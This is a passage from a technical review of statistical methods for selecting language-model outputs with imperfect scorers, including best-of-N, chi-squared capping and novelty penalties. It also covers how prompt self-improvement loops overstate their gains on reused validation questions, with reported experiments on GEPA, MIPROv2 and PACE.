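Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers sampled from the generator, with scores and true values on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the generator, so the average squared error of the chosen answers is at most Nε², and their average error is at most √N · ε. With ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.4 for 16 candidates and 1, the entire scale, for 100.

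Too few candidates may not include a good answer. Huang and colleagues measure this risk with a coverage coefficient C, which is 100 if right answers make up 1% of the generator's output. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the regret is

C/N + √N · ε.

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. At the best N, the regret is about (Cε²)^(1/3), and in the worst case best-of-N can't improve on this dependence on ε. For any selection method, the worst-case regret is at least about √C · ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the two expressions equal 0.046 and 0.010.

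Their own method comes close to the lower figure. It maximizes the average score minus κ times the χ² divergence, a penalty based on the squared relative change in each answer's probability. The solution multiplies an answer's original probability by

max(0, (S − ℓ)/κ),

where ℓ is a cutoff. In practice:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Set ℓ so that the multipliers average 1.
3. Go through a second set of candidates (the experiments reuse the first) and accept each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible one. Return the first accepted candidate, or an ordinary answer if there is none.

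For example, if four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and κ is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the multipliers are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. With κ = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.7, and only the top answer can be chosen.

On this scale, no multiplier can exceed 1 + 1/κ, however many candidates there are. If the generator produces a terrible answer once in 10,000 draws and that answer gets the highest possible score, picking the highest-scored of 10,000 candidates would return it 63% of the time. With κ = 0.1, the multiplier is at most 11, so the method returns it at most about 0.1% of the time.

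Huang and colleagues prove that with the right κ, the regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. That κ is about ε/√C, but developers usually know neither ε nor C.

The table compares the method with best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. It shows each one's percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer from a small language model, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

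| Reward model | School maths, best-of-N | School maths, with cap | Harder maths, best-of-N | Harder maths, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The clearest gain is for the weakest reward model, where best-of-N had lowered accuracy. Most other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned κ but not the number of candidates for best-of-N. They suspect that right-or-wrong grading hides some of the benefit. For tasks graded this way, their theory predicts that best-of-N is already close to optimal if N is well chosen.

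### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The cap limits all answers in the same way, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu and colleagues instead estimate for each answer how unfamiliar it is to the reward model, and lower its score accordingly. They call this caution:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the generator. No quality labels are necessary.
2. Record the reward model's internal features for each answer, taken from one of its middle or later layers.
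3. Train a small second network to predict those features from the answer.
4. When choosing among N candidates, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from each score, and take the highest result.

The second network should predict well for answers like those it learned from and badly for unusual ones. The method assumes the reward model is also less reliable on unusual answers. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty beats best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, but only under strong conditions on both networks.

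They trained the second network on GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K, harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
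| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at 512 candidates by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues cite a gain of 15.5%, which is the relative increase from the reward model's final accuracy to the highest accuracy with caution. On the other two tests, the penalty alone did best, so adding the reward model's score made the choice worse. These results are for OASST, the reward model that did worst with best-of-N in Huang and colleagues' tests, so they don't show how much caution would help a better one.

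Accuracy depends on which features the second network predicts. When it had to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. A larger second network made smaller prediction errors but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because it could also predict the features of unusual answers and so no longer flagged them.

Some of the improvement may come from recognizing the right format. The prompt asked for the final number after a particular marker. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the marker. Caution moved it down to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

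### Good answers that look unusual

Both kinds of pessimism can work against the best answer, because it may itself be unusual. Yu and colleagues make this objection to Huang and colleagues' method, which they consider too conservative. The method's cap does limit good answers as much as bad ones. If the generator solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and κ is 0.1, the method returns the right answer at most 1.1% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. With the same reward model, best-of-N would find it 63% of the time from 1,000 candidates.

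Much of this loss comes from using a κ that is much too large for an accurate reward model. According to the theory, κ should be about 0.0003 when C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. The largest possible multiplier is then over 3,000, which is enough for the rare right answer to be selected. But a developer who sets one κ for all prompts has to compromise between prompts where the reward model's top scores are reliable and prompts where they aren't.

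The objection also applies to caution, which penalizes unfamiliar answers whether or not the reward model has misjudged them. An original proof in an unusual layout could get a large penalty even though it deserves its high score. The tests of caution would hardly reveal this problem, because they use questions with short known answers and give no extra credit for an original solution.

Rejecting some good answers is worthwhile if it improves the average. If a familiar answer has a 70% chance of being right, an unusual answer with a higher score is the better choice only if more than 70% of unusual answers with such a score are right. The same logic applies to shrinkage, which pulls noisier scores further toward the mean. Developers can measure how often unusual, high-scoring answers are right by having people check a sample. If most are right, the penalty is too strong. For tasks with a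 proof checker or a reliable test suite, developers can also check an unusual top-scoring answer before rejecting it.

### A better evaluator or more candidates

All these rules assume a fixed scorer, but a developer can also use less compute to generate candidates and more to evaluate each one. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares the two options. A direct evaluator reads an answer and outputs a score. A reasoning evaluator is a language model that writes a long analysis before judging whether the answer is correct, and its probability of saying yes is the score. It can judge the answer as a whole or judge each step separately, and the stepwise method takes about ten analyses per answer.

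The tests covered mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions, with answers from three language models. Using similar computation, reasoning evaluators choosing among 8 answers did better than direct evaluators choosing among 64, by 4.3% to 6.6%. Their results were also less likely to level off or decline as answers were added. The advantage was greatest for programming, where the direct evaluators' choices got much worse with more answers, possibly because many of them were trained only on mathematics.

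Under the normal model, the winner's expected lead in true value is proportional to k(N) times the correlation between scores and true values for the same prompt. Since k is 1.42 for 8 candidates and 2.34 for 64, a reasoning evaluator choosing from 8 needs a correlation 1.65 times as high to match a direct evaluator choosing from 64. If the direct evaluator's correlation is 0.5, the reasoning evaluator needs 0.82. If the direct evaluator's correlation is above 0.61, even a perfect reasoning evaluator can't match it with only 8 candidates. The extra compute for a reasoning evaluator is therefore most worthwhile when the direct evaluator is poor, especially if the direct evaluator's choices get worse with more candidates.

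Best-of-64 is a weak baseline if the direct evaluator's results peaked at a smaller N, as they seem to have done for programming. A fairer test would compare the reasoning evaluator with a direct one at its best N, which may require much less compute. The results also come from tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they don't show whether long analyses improve judgments of creative or scientific writing.

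## Selecting repeatedly on the same evaluation data

Best-of-N makes a separate choice for every prompt. A self-improvement loop makes a chain of choices, in which each winner becomes the version that later candidates have to beat. A language model can run such a loop on its own instructions:

1. Start with a short instruction and score it on a small set of test questions.
2. Show the language model the current instruction and some of the mistakes made with it, and ask for several rewrites.
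3. Score every rewrite on the same questions.
4. If the best rewrite scores higher than the current instruction, adopt it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The current instruction is called the incumbent, and the rule in step 4 is called greedy acceptance. The scorer here is a finite test set with known answers, not a learned model. Its errors depend on which questions it happens to contain, so a larger set has smaller errors, and a new set has independent errors.

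When a developer repeatedly uses a fixed reward model to make selections, errors that favour the incumbent can also build up over the rounds, and the score used to make the choices is a poor measure of progress. The remedies work less well here, because a reward model's systematic errors recur on new prompts.

### How luck builds up

Hu and Tang call the incumbent's score on the selection set minus its true accuracy its inflation. When a rewrite replaces the incumbent, the measured gain exceeds the true gain by the new inflation minus the old. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the total gain is overstated by

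inflation of the final instruction − inflation of the starting instruction.

Nobody selected the starting instruction for its score, so that score is not inflated on average. After 20 rounds with four rewrites each, the final instruction may be the highest-scoring of 80 rewrites. Suppose all rewrites are equally good and each score has its own error, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The top score among four rewrites would then be about 8 points too high, and the top score among 80 about 19 points too high. In practice most later rewrites are worse than the current instruction, so inflation grows more slowly.

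### A pre-registered test

Hu and Tang measured the inflation with Qwen language models that solved the tasks and rewrote their own instructions. The models sorted questions into the 50 categories of the TREC dataset, sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, and the model wrote four new versions per round. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

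They fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run, and used eight random seeds for every combination of setting, acceptance rule and selection-set size. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions |
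|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On that task, the selection scores of runs with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points on average, but accuracy did not improve. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but did not detectably improve them on GSM8K.

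Inflation grew over the rounds. With 16 questions, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20, relative to the starting instruction's inflation.

Hu and Tang then compared individual replacements with their normal model, which includes the error that all rewards share because they face the same incumbent. The model strictly applies only to the first round, before the questions have influenced any choice. They took the distribution of true effects from earlier pilot runs. With 16 questions, the gains from the 21 first-round replacements were overestimated by an average of 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the average overestimate was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. With 256 questions, the average was 0.1 and the prediction was 1.3.

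The match doesn't hold in every setting. With 16 questions, the reported gains from the smaller model's replacements were too high by an average of 1.9 points on TREC, where the normal model implied 5.9, and by 12.9 points on Banking77, where it implied 7.0. Each average covers only four to six replacements, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on the formula to correct the reported gain of a single run.

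### GEPA and MIPROv2

Because a one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, Hu and Tang also started the loop from a competent instruction, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B as solver and rewriter. They tested two established prompt optimizers as well.

GEPA has a language model revise a prompt using transcripts of failures. It first tests each revision on a few training questions (three in the original paper's experiments, *GEPA*, 2025). If the revision does better, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to a pool. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best validation score. MIPROv2 first writes a list of instructions, then searches among them using validation scores.

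| Method | Task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, competent start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
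| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The rows for GEPA show its results after 2,250 scored answers, starting from a one-sentence instruction. Validation scores on 16 questions overstated its gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. When GEPA started from one of its own best prompts, it reported a gain of 25 points on each task, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1. (These results don't discredit GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets.)

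Yet GEPA found prompts that were about as good with 16 validation questions as with 256. Within the same budget, the small set let it collect 91 prompts instead of 9, which apparently made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with either set, so it didn't get this benefit, and the larger set doubled its held-out gain on TREC. A small validation set can therefore be sensible for search when it lets the optimizer try more candidates, even though its scores are useless for measuring progress.

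Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. They also simulated how large the best measured gain would be if no candidate were truly better than the starting point. The table gives their results for the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, and MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The scoring measure differs between rows.

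| Optimizer and task | Gain on validation questions | Median gain from noise alone | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0, but SkillOpt had tried 20 versions on 50 questions and GEPA only three on 100. Only GEPA's gain was distinguishable from noise, and most of it carried over to new questions. The simulation isn't a reliable test, though, because it treats successive candidates as independent. With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but its performance on new questions fell by 3.2.

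*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found a smaller gap. Its 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions, so about two thirds of the validation gain carried over.

### Better decisions without better runs

If greedy acceptance adopts so many lucky rewrites, a stricter rule should help. Hu and Tang tried three:

- A significance test, McNemar's, adopts the best rewrite only if it beats the incumbent at the 5% level on the questions where their results differ.
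- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half, which is a form of sample splitting.
- The calibrated threshold is the switching threshold from the section on replacing a default, with the average and spread of true effects taken from pilot runs. It also requires a positive measured gain.

They first tested the rules on isolated decisions, drawing new questions for each, and later in whole pre-registered runs that reused one set of questions. The table gives the average change in held-out accuracy per isolated decision and, for whole runs with 16 questions, the final result compared with greedy acceptance.

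| Rule | One decision, 16 questions | One decision, 128 questions | Whole run, compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 | 0.50 | |
| Significance test | 0.06 | 0.49 | about −5 |
| Select-then-confirm | 0.06 | 0.55 | −1.6 |
| Calibrated threshold | 0.28 | 0.66 | −2.1 |

With 16 questions, all three rules beat greedy acceptance on isolated decisions, but none did over whole runs. The whole-run differences for select-then-confirm and the calibrated threshold could be due to chance (standard errors of 1.2 and 1.1 points). But the 95% interval for the threshold runs from −4.3 to 0.1, so a benefit of more than 0.1 points is unlikely. The significance test did worst on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

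The rules helped with isolated decisions mainly because they adopted fewer rewrites. Greedy acceptance adopted a rewrite in 44% of decisions and the calibrated threshold in 8%, but a similar share of the adopted rewrites were harmful (58% and 59%). In a whole run on reused questions, greedy acceptance may come to adopt fewer rewrites without any such rule.

Hu and Tang suggest that this happens because a lucky incumbent's score is harder for later rewrites to beat. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 50% and it got 8 of 16 questions right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 55% then has a 56% chance of scoring higher, and one with 40% has a 14% chance. If the incumbent got 10 right by luck instead, these chances fall to 20% and 2%. The inflated score makes the loop reject some good rewrites, but it reduces the chance of accepting bad ones proportionally more. When most rewrites are harmful,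 a further threshold would therefore prevent few additional mistakes.

This calculation assumes that the rewrite doesn't benefit from the same luck as the incumbent. A rewrite that changes only a few words may get the same questions right by luck, in which case the incumbent's luck doesn't make it harder to beat. Similarly, if a reward model overrates long answers, it would often overrate the rewrites of a long answer too, since they tend to be long.

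Some of the results fit the explanation. When the incumbent had already won on the same 16 questions, adopted rewrites overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points implied by the model for fresh questions. In a small exploratory test on TREC, greedy acceptance adopted 33 rewrites over three runs when it used 64 new questions every round, and 16 when it reused the same set. The final gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with the reused set. But the runs with new questions also produced fewer valid rewrites per round, and three seeds on one task provide little evidence.

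Hu and Tang did not isolate the causal effect of the incumbent's inflated score. That would take runs that differ only in this inflation, which could be removed in some runs by replacing the incumbent's score with its held-out accuracy before each comparison. It is also unclear whether the inflated score blocks real improvements. In late rounds, 14% of rewrites appeared slightly better than the incumbent on the held-out questions, but by less than the measurement could reliably detect.

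The timing of the gains is another possible explanation. On TREC, the first round produced 38% to 54% of the Qwen2.5 loops' final gain. The isolated test averages over all rounds, including many late ones in which nearly every rewrite is harmful and rejecting everything is right. A rule that rejects a good first rewrite loses far more than it saves by rejecting harmful ones later. Poor calibration can also hurt. On GSM8K, the threshold relied on a single pilot run and ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance.

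### Testing each rewrite by betting

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, reached a more favourable verdict on strict acceptance. The PACE method compares a rewrite with the incumbent one question at a time and skips questions that both get right or both get wrong:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Bet half of it that the rewrite wins the next question on which the two differ. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5.
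3. Adopt the rewrite as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the questions run out first, keep the incumbent.

If the rewrite is no better, each bet at best breaks even on average, so the average wealth never exceeds 1 and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds however often someone checks the wealth, so the test can stop early. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests a hundred useless rewrites could still accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang add that picking the best of several rewrites before testing, or reusing the questions, removes the guarantee even for a single decision.

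ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 reused questions for selection and 120 fresh ones as an audit. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it produced a large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which produced no improvement in the audit. PACE made only the one useful change. Both methods reached the same final accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. PACE reached a higher accuracy with the 3-billion-parameter model, but the difference was within the variation between seeds. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE.

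In another experiment, the models' answers were partly random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made almost no changes. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs on Banking77, but not in the pre-registered ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least eight more wins than losses. On 40 questions that is a lead of 20 points, which PACE's large planted gain cleared easily. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller gain of about 18 points, PACE achieved 14 and greedy acceptance all 18. On 16 questions the required lead is 50 points, and Hu and Tang found that PACE rarely adopted anything. A strict test costs little when a run offers one huge improvement or none, and a great deal when progress consists of several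 moderate steps, as on TREC. (Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs used McNemar's test, not PACE.)

### Reporting the gain

Developers can measure a loop's result separately, whatever rule the loop uses. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the late incumbent on 64 questions not used in selection. This takes 128 scored answers, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score its rewrites. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the reported gain, in points.

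| Way of estimating the gain | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The loop's own scores, shrunk | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 64 fresh questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

With 16 selection questions, the audit removed an average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7. Shrinkage, with a weight estimated from the loop's data, removed most of the average bias, but its estimate for a single setting could still be 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high. Shrinkage can't correct the error that all rewrites share.

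An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. If two instructions differ in correctness on about 20% of questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy on 64 questions is roughly √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 500 questions. In loops with 256 selection questions, the small audit was less accurate than the loop's own score, because that score had little bias left and the audit added noise.

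*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate reporting method, SIREN, for use after a search has ended. SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts and splits a separate pool of questions in half ten times. In each split, it sets each prompt's weight from scores on one half and measures the weighted average accuracy on the other. It then averages over the splits and calculates a confidence interval with a bootstrap over questions. The interval's guarantee applies to the frozen shortlist, so it doesn't cover variation from rerunning the search.

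In tests with eleven language models on mathematics and law questions, the best prompt's score exceeded SIREN's reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. Most of this gap probably comes from how SIREN calculates the reference, not from a winner's curse. SIREN weights prompts by the exponential of their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a prompt that is 5 points more accurate gets only 5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and a good prompt should exceed it.

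Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation error with a difference between deployment rules. When they compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data accuracy of its own rule, the best prompt's score was typically off by 0.22 points and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. Both methods were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether tuning had beaten the default. The best prompt's score was hardly inflated here, presumably because the search had used other questions and only the final choice from the shortlist used the separate pool.
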